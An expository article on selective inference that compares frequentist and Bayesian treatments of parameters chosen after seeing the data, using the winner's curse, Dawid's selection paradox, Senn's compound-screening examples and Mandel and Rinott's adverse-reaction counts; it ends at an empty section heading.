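# Bayesian inference for parameters and models chosen using the data

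## What goes wrong when the data choose the question

Selective inference is the part of statistics that deals with conclusions about quantities an analyst chose after looking at the data. For example, a laboratory tests ten compounds and reports on the one that did best, or an economist tries many regression models and publishes the coefficients of the one that fitted well. Both use the same observations twice, first to choose the question and then to answer it. Statisticians call the first use *selection* and have long known that it can make the usual measures of uncertainty unreliable. They disagree about whether this is also true of a Bayesian analysis. Some hold that Bayes' theorem already accounts for everything the analyst saw, while others hold that the analyst must include the selection in the model.

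### The basic terms, with one normal example

Suppose a laboratory measures the effect of a single treatment. The true effect, θ, is a *parameter*, a fixed but unknown number. The measurement, y, equals θ plus a random error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation of this error, called the *standard error* of the estimate, is 1. The laboratory observes y = 2.

The usual 95% *confidence interval* is y ± 1.96, here 0.04 to 3.96. The 95% describes the method. If the laboratory repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain θ, whatever its value. This long-run proportion is the method's *coverage*, and frequentists judge methods by it.

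A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what is known or believed about θ before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability density of the observed y, viewed as a function of θ. When y = 2, it is high for θ near 2 and almost zero at θ = −3. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution of θ given the data. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

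If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance λ², the posterior is normal with mean yλ²/(1 + λ²) and variance λ²/(1 + λ²). For λ = 1 and y = 2, the mean is 1 and the variance 0.5, so the credible interval runs from −0.39 to 2.39. The prior moves the estimate halfway to zero, an effect called shrinkage. For λ = 10 there is almost no shrinkage, and the interval is 0.03 to 3.93. As λ goes to infinity, the prior gives every value of θ equal weight. With this *flat prior*, which analysts often use to express ignorance, the credible interval is 0.04 to 3.96, the same as the confidence interval. But the Bayesian's 95% is the probability that θ is in the interval given this y, while the frequentist's is how often the interval would contain a given θ over many y's.

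### Ten treatments that do nothing

Now suppose the laboratory tests ten treatments whose true effects are all 0. The estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1, and the laboratory reports only the treatment with the largest estimate.

The largest of the ten estimates falls below a value x exactly when all ten do. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and φ(x) is its density, then the largest estimate falls below x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰ and has density 10φ(x)Φ(x)⁹. Its mean, found by numerical integration, is 1.54. A worthless treatment chosen because it had the largest estimate therefore looks, on average, about one and a half standard errors better than it is.

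The ordinary interval for the winner is its estimate ± 1.96, which contains the true value 0 when the estimate lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Each estimate is below 1.96 with probability 0.975, so all ten are with probability 0.975¹⁰ = 0.776. (The chance that even the largest is below −1.96 is a negligible 0.025¹⁰.) Coverage therefore drops from 95% to about 78%, and with a hundred such treatments it would drop to 8%.

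With only two treatments, the interval's coverage would still be exactly 95%, since 0.975² − 0.025² = 0.95, even though the larger of the two estimates exceeds the truth by 0.56 on average. Bias in an estimate and incorrect coverage of its interval are different problems, and either can occur without the other.

Estimates chosen for being large tend to exceed the true values, a problem called the *winner's curse*. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives examples of what analysts choose in this way, including treatments, models with the best benchmark scores and model features with the highest importance scores. It notes that such winners often do worse in later experiments than the first estimates suggested. The size of the problem depends on how clear the winner is. In simulations in *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), ordinary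 90% intervals for the winner contained the true value in under 1% of datasets when no candidate had any real advantage, in 78% when the signal was of medium strength, and in 89% when it was strong. A candidate that is far ahead of the rest wins nearly every time, so its selection depends little on chance. In the same simulations, when there was no signal, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time for subgroups found by a regression-tree algorithm and 37% of the time for clusters estimated from the data.

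An analyst could avoid these problems by fixing every question in advance, but that would rule out exploring the data for new questions. Neufeld and colleagues quote John Tukey, who in 1969 called it "an obvious mistake" to concentrate on confirmation at the expense of exploration, because exploration is needed to produce new knowledge.

### Describing the rule: p(y) and s(θ)

García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, describe selection with two functions. The *selection function* p(y) is the probability that the analyst chooses a given parameter for study when the data are y. The *selection probability* s(θ) is the probability that the analyst chooses that parameter when its true value is θ, which is the average of p(y) over the distribution of the data given θ.

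In the laboratory's trial, the selection function for treatment 3 is 1 when the third estimate is the largest and 0 otherwise. Its selection probability s(θ) depends on all ten true effects, so θ here stands for the whole list. If all ten are 0, each treatment is equally likely to be selected and s(θ) = 0.1. If treatment 3 has a true effect of 2 and the rest have none, s(θ) rises to about 0.67, and each of the other nine has a selection probability under 0.04.

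In a simpler example, a researcher studies a single treatment and writes it up only if its estimate exceeds 1.96. Then p(y) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and s(θ) = Φ(θ − 1.96). The values in the table follow from the normal distribution. The last column shows the *selective coverage* of the ordinary interval, which is its coverage over only the occasions when the researcher selected the parameter.

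| True effect θ | s(θ) | Average estimate, when reported | Selective coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 2.34 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.49 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2.77 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 4.05 | 97% |

In the top row, where the treatment does nothing, every published interval excludes the true value, because an estimate above 1.96 always produces an interval above 0. García Rasines and Young use a rule of this kind to illustrate the "file drawer" problem, in which many researchers study a treatment with no effect and publish only their positive tests, so readers will see evidence of an effect that does not exist. In the bottom row, s(θ) is close to 1 and selection hardly matters.

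The selection probability p(y) falls between 0 and 1 when the analyst adds random noise before applying the selection rule. Statisticians do this deliberately to leave more information for the later inference. If the researcher adds a standard normal draw to the estimate and selects it when the sum exceeds 1.96, an estimate of 1.5 has a 32% chance of selection and one of 2.5 has a 71% chance.

### Choosing a question is different from losing part of the sample

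Selection in this sense is easily confused with sampling bias, an older problem in which the question stays fixed but some observations never reach the analyst. R. A. Fisher treated a classic case in 1934. Geneticists wanted to know how often two carriers of the gene for albinism have an albino child. They could recognise such parents only through an affected child, so carrier couples with no albino children never entered the sample.

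Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, tabulates figures that show how far this can mislead. Among 40 recorded two-child families, 31 had one albino child and 9 had two, so 49 of the 80 children, or 61%, were albino, where the genetic theory gives 25%. These figures are consistent with the theory if a family's chance of being recorded is proportional to its number of albino children. At 25% per child, a two-child family has one albino child with probability 6/16 and two with probability 1/16. Weighting these probabilities by the number of albino children gives a ratio of 6 × 1 to 1 × 2, or 3 to 1, which predicts 30 and 10 among the 40 families. Over families of all sizes, Rao found that a weight proportional to the square root of the number of albino children fitted better, so the form of the correction was open to question, although some correction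 was clearly needed.

The geneticists chose their question before they saw any families. The laboratory with ten treatments has all ten estimates, but it chose its question after seeing them. García Rasines and Young distinguish the two cases on this basis and add a mathematical difference. When each family enters the sample independently with its own probability, the selection function is a product of separate terms, one per family, and the families remain independent after the correction. When selection depends on a maximum or a test statistic, the correction makes the observations dependent, and except in trivial cases this dependence does not weaken as the sample grows.

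In the albinism study, the ordinary likelihood is wrong for the recorded families. A wrong likelihood yields a wrong posterior whatever the prior, so a Bayesian has as much reason as a frequentist to correct it. In the ten-treatment trial, picking a winner does not change the likelihood of the ten estimates, so a Bayesian does not have this reason to make a correction.

### Three frequentist repairs

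Frequentists have three main ways to restore coverage. The first is to widen the intervals until they hold simultaneously for every parameter the analyst might have chosen. For ten treatments, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the ten and so replaces ± 1.96 with ± 2.81. The guarantee then holds however the analyst chooses. The second is to condition on the selection by replacing the ordinary density of the data, f(y; θ), with their density among the datasets that lead to this choice, f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ). For a winner, this means treating its estimate as a normal variable that had to exceed the runner-up's. The interval is wider when the winner's margin is smaller. If the winner's estimate is 2.5 and the runner-up's is 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 4.4; if the runner-up's is 2.4, it runs from about −34 to 3.5. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by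 Kivaranovic and Leeb that the expected length of such intervals can be infinite, and they note that the method also requires a selection rule that someone can write down. The third is to split the data, choosing the question with one part and answering it with the other. If each of the ten estimates averages twenty replicates, the laboratory can pick the winner using ten replicates of each treatment and estimate its effect from the winner's other ten. This permits any amount of informal exploration in the first half, but the standard error of the final estimate grows from 1 to 1.41, and splitting is impossible where each treatment has only one observation.

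### The same interval, two verdicts

Suppose the winning estimate in the laboratory's trial is 2.5. The uncorrected frequentist interval is 0.54 to 4.46. It fails the frequentist's own standard, because when all ten treatments are null, the method that produced it misses the winner's true effect 22% of the time. A Bayesian who puts a flat prior on each of the ten effects gets a posterior for the winner's effect with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1, and so reports the same interval.

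The statistician Philip Dawid, who set out the problem in 1994, held that this Bayesian has nothing to correct, because the posterior already conditions on the data that made the treatment the winner. His abstract, which Senn (2013) reproduces in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, grants that an allowance for selection "seems intuitively sensible", but says that the Bayesian needs none even when the Bayesian answer closely mimics the unadjusted classical one. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, ask why, if everyone agrees that the uncorrected frequentist analysis is invalid after selection, the same result would be correct when a Bayesian argument leads to it. The question is still open. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) states that frequentist methods require an explicit model of the selection and that for Bayesians the need is "less clear".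 Either the flat-prior Bayesian can keep an interval that the frequentist must give up, or something is wrong with the prior, with the updating, or with using coverage as the test.

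## The argument that a Bayesian need not adjust

Dawid argued that when the unadjusted posterior is unreasonable, the problem is the prior rather than the updating, and he warned that some of the most widely used priors can cause this. His paper, "Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference", appeared in *Multivariate analysis and its applications* (Anderson, Fang and Olkin, 1994).

### Conditioning on the selection adds nothing

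Suppose an analyst has data y and chose the parameter θ by a rule that looks only at y. Write S for the event that the rule picks θ. An analyst who worries about selection might want the distribution of θ given both y and S. By Bayes' theorem this is proportional to

π(θ) × f(y; θ) × P(S | y, θ),

where π(θ) is the prior and f(y; θ) the likelihood. Since the rule looks only at the data, the last factor is the selection function p(y), which has the same value for every θ. It therefore cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior to a total probability of 1, leaving π(θ)f(y; θ), the unadjusted posterior. The selection probability s(θ) never enters, because it averages over all the data that might have occurred and the posterior uses only the data that did.

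The researcher in the earlier example reports a treatment only if its estimate exceeds 1.96. Suppose half of all treatments have a true effect of 0 and half have a true effect of 2. The chance of passing is 0.025 for the first group and 0.516 for the second, so a reader who learns only that a treatment passed should put the probability of a real effect at 0.954. A reader who learns that the estimate was exactly 2 should put it at 0.881, because the likelihood is 0.054 for a true effect of 0 and 0.399 for a true effect of 2. Learning that the treatment also passed the threshold should not change this second reader's probability, because every treatment with an estimate of 2 passes.

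Dawid concluded that "for a Bayesian, the face-value approach is fully valid", where "face value" means analysing the chosen parameter as if the analyst had picked it in advance. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, calls this view the conventional wisdom and says people generally find it counterintuitive.

The cancellation requires that the rule use nothing besides the data that bears on θ. If a chemist picks a compound partly because of earlier results that nobody recorded, P(S | y, θ) varies with θ and stays in the formula. The posterior must also use all the data that the rule used. In an example from Senn, this condition fails because someone takes 200 replicates of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the highest of the ten sample means. A Bayesian who knows this has to allow for it. Suppose each sample mean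 has a standard error of 1 and the highest is 2.5. Under a flat prior, an analyst who ignored the selection would estimate 2.5. The highest of ten such means exceeds the truth by 1.54 on average, so the correct posterior mean is 0.96. An analyst who had all 200 replicates would average them, and it would not matter which sample had the highest mean.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, writes out Dawid's argument and finds that it also requires the parameter and the data to be drawn together from their joint distribution, with selection acting on the pair. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* attaches the same condition to its theorem that no adjustment is necessary. Much of the later dispute is about when this condition holds.

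### The likelihood principle

Dawid's argument is closely tied to the more general thesis that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown θ lies in the likelihood function for the data actually observed (Berger and Wolpert, *The likelihood principle*, 1988). Two sets of data whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor must then lead to the same conclusions about θ.

Lecture notes from Duke University give the standard example. Two experimenters want to know whether the success rate θ of some trial exceeds one half. One decides in advance on ten trials and sees 7 successes. The other continues until the third failure, which comes after 7 successes. Their likelihoods are 120θ⁷(1 − θ)³ and 36θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The factors 120 and 36 cancel in any posterior, so with a flat prior both experimenters get a probability of 0.113 that θ is at most one half. Their p-values differ because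 a p-value depends on results that did not occur, and the two designs allow different ones. If θ is one half, the chance of a result at least this favourable is 0.172 in the first design and 0.090 in the second.

The same reasoning applies when θ is chosen after seeing the data. The probability density of observing y and then choosing θ is f(y; θ)p(y), which is proportional to f(y; θ) because p(y) does not involve θ. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle must therefore draw the same conclusion with or without the selection. Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, explain the Bayesian's indifference to selection in this way, but they also point out a limit. If the right density for the data is f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ), the likelihoods are no longer proportional, because s(θ) varies with θ, and the principle no longer implies the same conclusion. The principle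 therefore cannot be used to decide which density is right. Mandel and Rinott add that Bayesians can ignore selection only if they choose the model, the prior and the loss function (the penalty they attach to each kind of error) before seeing the data. Dawid's argument does not justify using an observation twice, as a laboratory does if it sees a winning estimate of 2.5 and then centres its prior near 2.

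Many statisticians reject the likelihood principle because of its consequences. Berger and Wolpert themselves say that it rules out coverage, significance levels and error probabilities as measures of evidence. *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”* (2015), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, objects that this removes the direct means of allowing for cherry picking and data dredging, which alter the error probabilities but not the likelihood. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) extends the objection to trials that stop when the results look good. A trial that tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has a 14% chance of a false positive when the treatment does nothing, but under the likelihood principle this stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence.

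A Bayesian can answer part of this objection. If the analyst has the results for all ten treatments, the nine that did badly are in the data and can affect the posterior. This answer does not cover concealed results, as in Senn's case of the single treatment. Even with all the results, whether the nine affect the posterior for the tenth depends on the prior, and Dawid traced the problem to that choice of prior.

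### Why a wide prior misleads

Dawid accepted that the uncorrected frequentist interval is unreasonable after selection, and he held that any Bayesian analysis with nearly the same answer is unreasonable too. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines concludes that if the likelihood is correct, the prior must be at fault. A strict Bayesian could reject the premise by arguing that coverage is not a test of a posterior, but Dawid did not.

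His example is a single estimate Y, normal with mean θ and variance 1, which the analyst reports only if Y is above 0. The prior is again normal with mean 0 and variance λ², which gives a posterior mean of yλ²/(1 + λ²). A reported estimate exceeds θ on average by 1.53 when θ = −1, 0.80 when θ = 0, 0.29 when θ = 1 and less than 0.06 when θ is above 2, so it needs correcting for selection when θ is small but hardly at all when θ is large. A small λ shrinks the estimate downwards, as the correction should, but a large λ hardly shrinks it.

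The table shows what each choice of λ implies about the reported cases before anyone has seen an estimate.

| λ | Posterior mean when y = 1 | Chance that a reported θ exceeds 2 | Chance that a reported y is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | under 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.5% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 84% | 8% |

An analyst might choose λ = 10 to express ignorance. But under that prior, 84% of the reported parameters lie in the region where selection does almost no harm. The analyst leaves the estimate alone because the prior already implies that it needs no correction. Rasines and Young conclude that a prior that would be harmless without selection carries critical information when there is selection. If the true effects are small, the analyst will be wrong in most of the reported cases.

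An analyst who picks the largest estimate picks the one for which the choice of prior matters most. The posterior means under a flat prior and under λ = 1 differ by 0.25 when the estimate is 0.5 and by 1.25 when it is 2.5. Dawid made a similar point in a comment that Mayo posted beneath Senn's 2013 article. He wrote that when analysts select a parameter after looking at the data, sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated", and an uncritical choice of prior may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

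### The charge of determinism

One remedy would be to let the data correct the prior. A series of reported estimates all below 1 would be strong evidence against λ = 10, under which each estimate has only an 8% chance of being that low. But an analyst who gives each parameter its own independent normal prior, with a fixed mean and variance, cannot learn this way. Such priors are *conjugate*, meaning that with normal data they give a normal posterior, which makes the calculations easy. Dawid complained that conjugate priors for many parameters at once typically have an "unreasonable determinism".

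Senn, in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), explains the complaint by asking what the analyst must already know. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a single true effect lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95% probability, while the average of 10,000 independent effects lies between −0.02 and 0.02 with the same probability. So before measuring anything, the analyst is nearly certain about the population of effects, despite being unsure about each one. To show how much knowledge this is, Senn simulated true effects from a normal prior and tried to recover its shape from the simulated values. Ten or a hundred were far too few, and even a thousand gave only a fair fit. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), he wrote that priors which are fairly uninformative about a parameter are "infinitely informative about themselves".

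Suppose the laboratory with ten worthless treatments gives each effect an independent prior with λ = 10. Each effect then has about an 8% chance of lying within one standard error of 0. The chance that all ten do so is 0.08 to the tenth power, or about one in a hundred billion, so the ten vague priors together almost rule out the laboratory's actual situation. And since the effects are independent, nine estimates close to 0 give the laboratory no reason to doubt the tenth, although most people would take the nine as a sign that treatments of this sort do little.

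One commenter on Senn's 2013 post imagined measuring a baseball player's batting average, the activity of a yeast gene and a student's readiness for college, and then estimating whichever came out largest. Independent priors are appropriate here because none of these quantities provides information about the others. With a hundred batting averages, any two indicate where a typical one lies, and an analyst who uses independent priors discards that information. Mayo asked why a Bayesian should distrust the first posterior at all. If the only reason is that it disagrees with the frequentist answer, then the analyst is relying on the frequentist answer. The commenter's reply justifies changing the prior when the analyst can point to something known before the data came in, such as that the ten compounds are chemical relatives, but not when the only reason is that the result is unwelcome.

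### Senn's compounds with independent effects

Dawid's example was an agricultural trial of crop varieties. Senn worked through the problem for a laboratory that screens similar pharmaceutical compounds and picks the most active. Each compound has a true effect θᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an observed mean xᵢ that is normal around θᵢ with variance σ². If the effects are independent, the posterior mean of any θᵢ is xᵢ/(1 + σ²), which does not depend on how many other compounds the laboratory tested or how they performed.

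Senn set σ² = 4, so that the posterior mean is 0.2 times the observed mean, and ran 1,000 simulated experiments with ten compounds each. In 500 of them he took one compound at random, and in the other 500 he took the compound with the highest observed mean. He then fitted a line for each group, predicting the true effect from the observed mean. The slope was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the highest-scoring ones, a difference due only to chance.

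The winners did have higher observed means, and their true effects were higher too. In theory, the highest of ten observed means averages 3.44 here, while the true effect behind it averages 0.69. Using the winner's observed mean as the estimate of its effect would therefore overstate the effect fivefold on average. The ordinary Bayesian estimate of x/5 is right on average for the winners and for the others, provided that the true effects come from the distribution in the prior.

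### Compounds that share a class mean

Chemists often find compounds in families, by identifying one promising structure and testing its relatives. Senn represented this with a hierarchical model. The class has a mean effect μ, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 − γ², and each compound's effect θᵢ is normal around μ with variance γ². The two variances add up to 1, so the analysis of a compound tested alone is the same as before. The compounds' effects are independent when γ² = 1 and identical when γ² = 0.

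Suppose the laboratory tests p compounds, the winner has observed mean x, and the other p − 1 average x̄. The calculation starts with the class mean. Given only the other compounds, it is normal with mean z and variance r², where

z = (p − 1)(1 − γ²)x̄ / D, r² = (1 − γ²)(γ² + σ²) / D, and D = (p − 1)(1 − γ²) + γ² + σ².

The analyst therefore expects the winner's effect to be z, with variance r² + γ², before using the winner's own result, x. That result then moves the estimate a fraction w = (r² + γ²)/(r² + γ² + σ²) of the way from z to x, so the posterior mean is z + w(x − z).

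In Senn's numerical example, σ² = 1/2, the winner's observed value is 3 and the other compounds average 1. Under independence, the winner's posterior mean is 3/1.5 = 2. With five compounds and γ² = 0, z is 0.889, r² is 0.111 and w is 0.182, so the posterior mean is 0.889 + 0.182 × (3 − 0.889) = 1.27. The table gives the posterior mean for other settings.

| γ² | 2 compounds | 5 compounds | 100 compounds |
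|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the top rows the winner's estimate falls as the number of compounds grows, as a frequentist would expect. At γ² = 0.5 the number makes no difference, and between 0.5 and 1 the estimate rises above 2. The model gives less weight to the winner's own result, which lowers the estimate, but it also replaces the prior mean of 0 with a class mean close to 1, which raises it. The first effect is larger when the other compounds did worse on average than the winner's result would predict, and the second is larger when they did better. Given a winner at x, the model predicts (1 − γ²)x/(1 + σ²) for each of the others. An average of 1 therefore lowers the estimate when γ² = 0, where the prediction is 2, and raises it when γ² = 0.8, where the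 prediction is 0.4.

The hierarchical model can give an answer similar to the frequentist correction, but it does not adjust for selection. Its formula for the posterior mean does not include the fact that this compound came top. A compound chosen in advance, with the same result and the same average for the rest, would therefore have the same posterior mean, which is consistent with Dawid's argument. The estimate changes because the model now uses the other compounds' results as evidence.

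Senn found it "a little disturbing" that an analyst who tests one compound never needs γ², but that the estimate depends on it, sometimes heavily, once there is a second compound. With a hundred compounds, the winner's estimate ranges from 1.01 to above 2.2, depending on γ². Data from a single class also provide little information about how much classes differ, so that part of the model must come from earlier experience or from data on other classes, which empirical Bayes methods try to use. If the class belongs to a family of similar classes, the model needs a further level.

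### When the analyst sees only the winner

Senn repeated his simulation with a shared class mean, setting γ² = 0.5 and σ² = 4 and again testing ten compounds at a time. The lines for random compounds and for winners now clearly differed. This is consistent with Dawid's argument, because the lines predict a compound's true effect from its own observed mean alone. With a shared class mean, the other nine results also carry information about that effect, but the lines leave them out. Knowing that a compound came top supplies some of the missing information, because it means that the other nine results were all lower.

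Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derived the size of this effect exactly. They define the selection bias as the posterior mean of the winner's effect given its observed mean x, minus the posterior mean given x and the fact that x was the largest. If the analyst conditions on all p results in both terms, the difference is zero, as Dawid held. If the analyst conditions on x alone, it is

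σ²(η² − γ²)/(1 + σ²) × (p − 1)h.

Here η² is the share of the measurement error variance that is specific to each compound, and it equals 1 when the errors are independent, as Senn assumed. The quantity h is the probability density at x of another compound's result, given that the winning compound's result was x and no other result was higher.

For Senn's settings and a winner at 3.25, a typical value, the estimate that ignores selection is 3.25/5 = 0.65. The exact posterior mean, given that 3.25 was the largest, is 0.400. Senn's fitted line gives 0.368 because it only approximates the true relation, which is a curve. The gap between 0.65 and 0.400 comes entirely from what selection implies about the other nine compounds. Their expected average is 0.33 given only that one compound scored 3.25, but it drops to −0.27 given also that none of them scored higher. An analyst who has all ten results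 can put the actual average of the other nine into the hierarchical formula. The posterior mean is then 0.40 if that average is −0.27 and 0.65 if it is 0.33, even though 3.25 is the largest in both cases.

The formula also shows when ignoring selection is harmless even for someone who sees only the winner. The bias is zero when η² = γ², as in Senn's first simulation, where both are 1. It vanishes as the measurements become precise, and also when the winner is so far above its expected rivals that h is close to 0. The bias can also be negative, in which case ignoring selection underestimates the winner. Suppose the laboratory tests all its compounds on one plate, so that their errors have a large shared part, while their true effects are independent. Low results for the other compounds then suggest that the plate was reading low, so the winner's true effect is probably higher than its own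 result indicates.

Senn's simulations, like Lu and Deng's formula, draw new true effects for the compounds in every repetition, along with new data. When a laboratory retests the same ten compounds, the data change but the true effects do not. Yekutieli recalculated Senn's example with the true effects fixed in this way and obtained a lower estimate for the winner.

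## Deciding whether selection can be ignored

Yekutieli's lower estimate for Senn's winner depends on a distinction that Mandel and Rinott had made with a simpler experiment, in which a statistician sees only some of a scientist's results. They found that what a Bayesian statistician should conclude depends on whether the unseen results concern the same parameter as the results the statistician sees.

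### A statistician who sees only the small counts

The scientist gives a drug to 20 people at a time and counts adverse reactions. If the count is two or more, the scientist works out a confidence interval alone. If it is 0 or 1, the scientist is unsure of the method and consults the statistician, who knows about this habit but not how many other experiments there were. If θ is the probability of a reaction, the chance that an experiment reaches the statistician is

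s(θ) = (1 − θ)²⁰ + 20θ(1 − θ)¹⁹ = (1 − θ)¹⁹(1 + 19θ).

This is 0.74 when θ = 0.05, 0.02 when θ = 0.25 and about 1 in 50,000 when θ = 0.5.

Mandel and Rinott compare two cases. In the first, the dose never changes and every experiment has the same θ. In the second, the dose varies and each experiment has its own θ, drawn independently from the prior. The table gives their 95% intervals, and the Bayesian intervals use a uniform prior.

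| Method | 0 reactions | 1 reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist, ignoring selection | 0 to 0.139 | 0.001 to 0.249 |
| Frequentist, conditioning on selection | 0 to 0.487 | 0.003 to 1 |
| Bayesian, each experiment has its own θ | 0.001 to 0.161 | 0.012 to 0.238 |
| Bayesian, all experiments share one θ | 0.003 to 0.698 | 0.062 to 0.978 |

The first row uses the standard exact method for a binomial count (with a one-sided bound for 0 reactions). The second row accounts for the statistician being able to see only a 0 or a 1. Given that the count was one of these, the chance that it was 1 is 20θ/(1 + 19θ), which is 51% when θ = 0.05 and 95% when θ = 0.5. The interval contains every θ for which the observed count had more than a 5% chance. A count of 1 therefore rules out only very small values of θ, because a 1 becomes more likely among the results the statistician can see as θ increases.

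The intervals in the first frequentist row achieve the scientist's goal, which is for 95% of all the intervals to be right, including those computed without help. The second row is for the statistician, who wants to be right in 95% of consultations. If θ is above 0.25 in every experiment, the first-row intervals are wrong in every consultation, since neither reaches 0.25. This has little effect on the scientist's overall success rate, because fewer than 2.5% of the experiments lead to a consultation. Mandel and Rinott conclude that frequentist theory cannot resolve this conflict. They call the statistician's life "tragic", since scientists mostly ask for help when the data are inconclusive.

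Whether the experiments share one θ makes a large difference to the Bayesian but none to the frequentist. Every experiment that ended with 0 reactions reaches the statistician, so if each experiment has its own θ, the values of θ among them follow the ordinary posterior, which has mean 0.045. Scientist and statistician then report the same interval. If all experiments share one θ, the posterior after 0 reactions is proportional to (1 − θ)/(1 + 19θ), and its mean is 0.18. After 1 reaction, the posterior mean is 0.09 with separate θs and 0.54 with a shared θ. The interval for the shared θ is then 0.062 to 0.978, close to the prior's 0.025 to 0.975, so the statistician has learned almost nothing. Mandel and Rinott prove that this posterior after a single reaction approaches the prior as the experiments grow.

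### What the discarded experiments contribute

The division by s(θ) follows from Bayes' theorem once the analyst includes the experiments that nobody reported. Suppose all experiments share one θ, the first t − 1 fail the selection rule, and the next one passes with result x. The probability of this sequence is (1 − s(θ))ᵗ⁻¹ f(x; θ). The statistician does not know t and so adds up the probabilities for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

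f(x; θ) × [1 + (1 − s(θ)) + (1 − s(θ))² + …] = f(x; θ)/s(θ).

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the selection-adjusted posterior. If each experiment has its own θ, a failed experiment contributes a factor that involves only its own θ. Averaging this factor over the prior gives a constant, so it does not affect the posterior for the experiment that passed.

The number of failed attempts is therefore valuable information. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* (Mandel and Rinott, 2009) replaces the scientist with a pharmaceutical company that publishes only experiments with few adverse reactions, and discusses whether it should reveal the others. Suppose the company ran four experiments at one dose, saw 4, 3, 5 and 1 adverse reactions, and published only the last. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of θ given all four results is 0.17. A reader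 who sees only the published result and ignores selection gets 0.09, and one who divides by s(θ) gets 0.54. A reader who also knows that three earlier experiments had too many reactions to be published, but not how many, gets 0.16, so disclosing the number of attempts leads to nearly the same estimate as disclosing all the results.

The adjusted estimate of 0.54 is high because the sum above puts no limit on the number of attempts. If θ were 0.5, the company would need about 50,000 experiments on average to get one it could publish, and the adjusted posterior allows for this possibility. If the company would have stopped after m attempts, the factor 1/s(θ) becomes [1 − (1 − s(θ))ᵐ]/s(θ). With m = 4, the estimate after a count of 1 is 0.12, much closer to 0.09 than to 0.54. With m = 1, the factor is 1 and the ordinary posterior is correct.

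*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* applies the same distinction to online product tests. A company does not need to adjust its estimates if it tests many different changes and launches those that pass a fixed criterion, but it must adjust if it tests one change to a recommender system several times and estimates the effect only from the tests that passed. Suppose effects, in units of the standard error, have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the threshold is 1.96, and a test passes with an estimate of 2.5. If this was the only test of that change, the posterior mean is 1.25. If the company would have repeated the test without limit until it passed, the posterior mean is 0.12. With a limit of five tests, it is 1.02, so the full adjustment, which assumes no limit, can shrink the estimate far too much even when a company repeats its tests.

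### Fixed, random and mixed parameters

Yekutieli generalised the two binomial cases. García Rasines presents them in his lecture notes as two sampling procedures. In the *fixed-parameter regime*, someone draws θ once from the prior π(θ) and repeatedly draws data for that θ until a dataset passes the selection rule. In the *random-parameter regime*, they draw a new θ with each new dataset until a pair passes.

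Under the fixed regime, every θ that anyone draws eventually leads to a selected dataset, so the distribution of θ among the selected cases is still π(θ). The data come from the density f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ), since only selected datasets remain. The joint density is therefore

π(θ) × f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ).

For observed data y, the factor p(y) is a constant, so the posterior is proportional to π(θ)f(y; θ)/s(θ).

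Under the random regime, a θ with a low selection probability usually disappears along with its rejected data. The distribution of θ among the selected cases is therefore π(θ)s(θ)/c, where c is the average of s(θ) over the prior. The selected data for any given θ have the same density as before. The joint density is

[π(θ)s(θ)/c] × [f(y; θ)p(y)/s(θ)] = π(θ)f(y; θ)p(y)/c,

and the posterior is the ordinary one. The factor s(θ) cancels because selection changes the distribution of the parameter and that of the data in opposite ways.

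Yekutieli adds a *mixed* regime for hierarchical models. Here the prior for θ depends on a higher-level quantity λ, such as the average effect of a class of drugs. Someone draws λ once and then redraws θ and y together until a pair passes. The adjustment divides by the chance of selection given λ, written s(λ), and the posterior for θ is proportional to

f(y; θ) × ∫ π(λ)π(θ | λ)/s(λ) dλ.

If s(λ) is the same for every λ, no adjustment is necessary.

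### Predicting a student's ability from a passing grade

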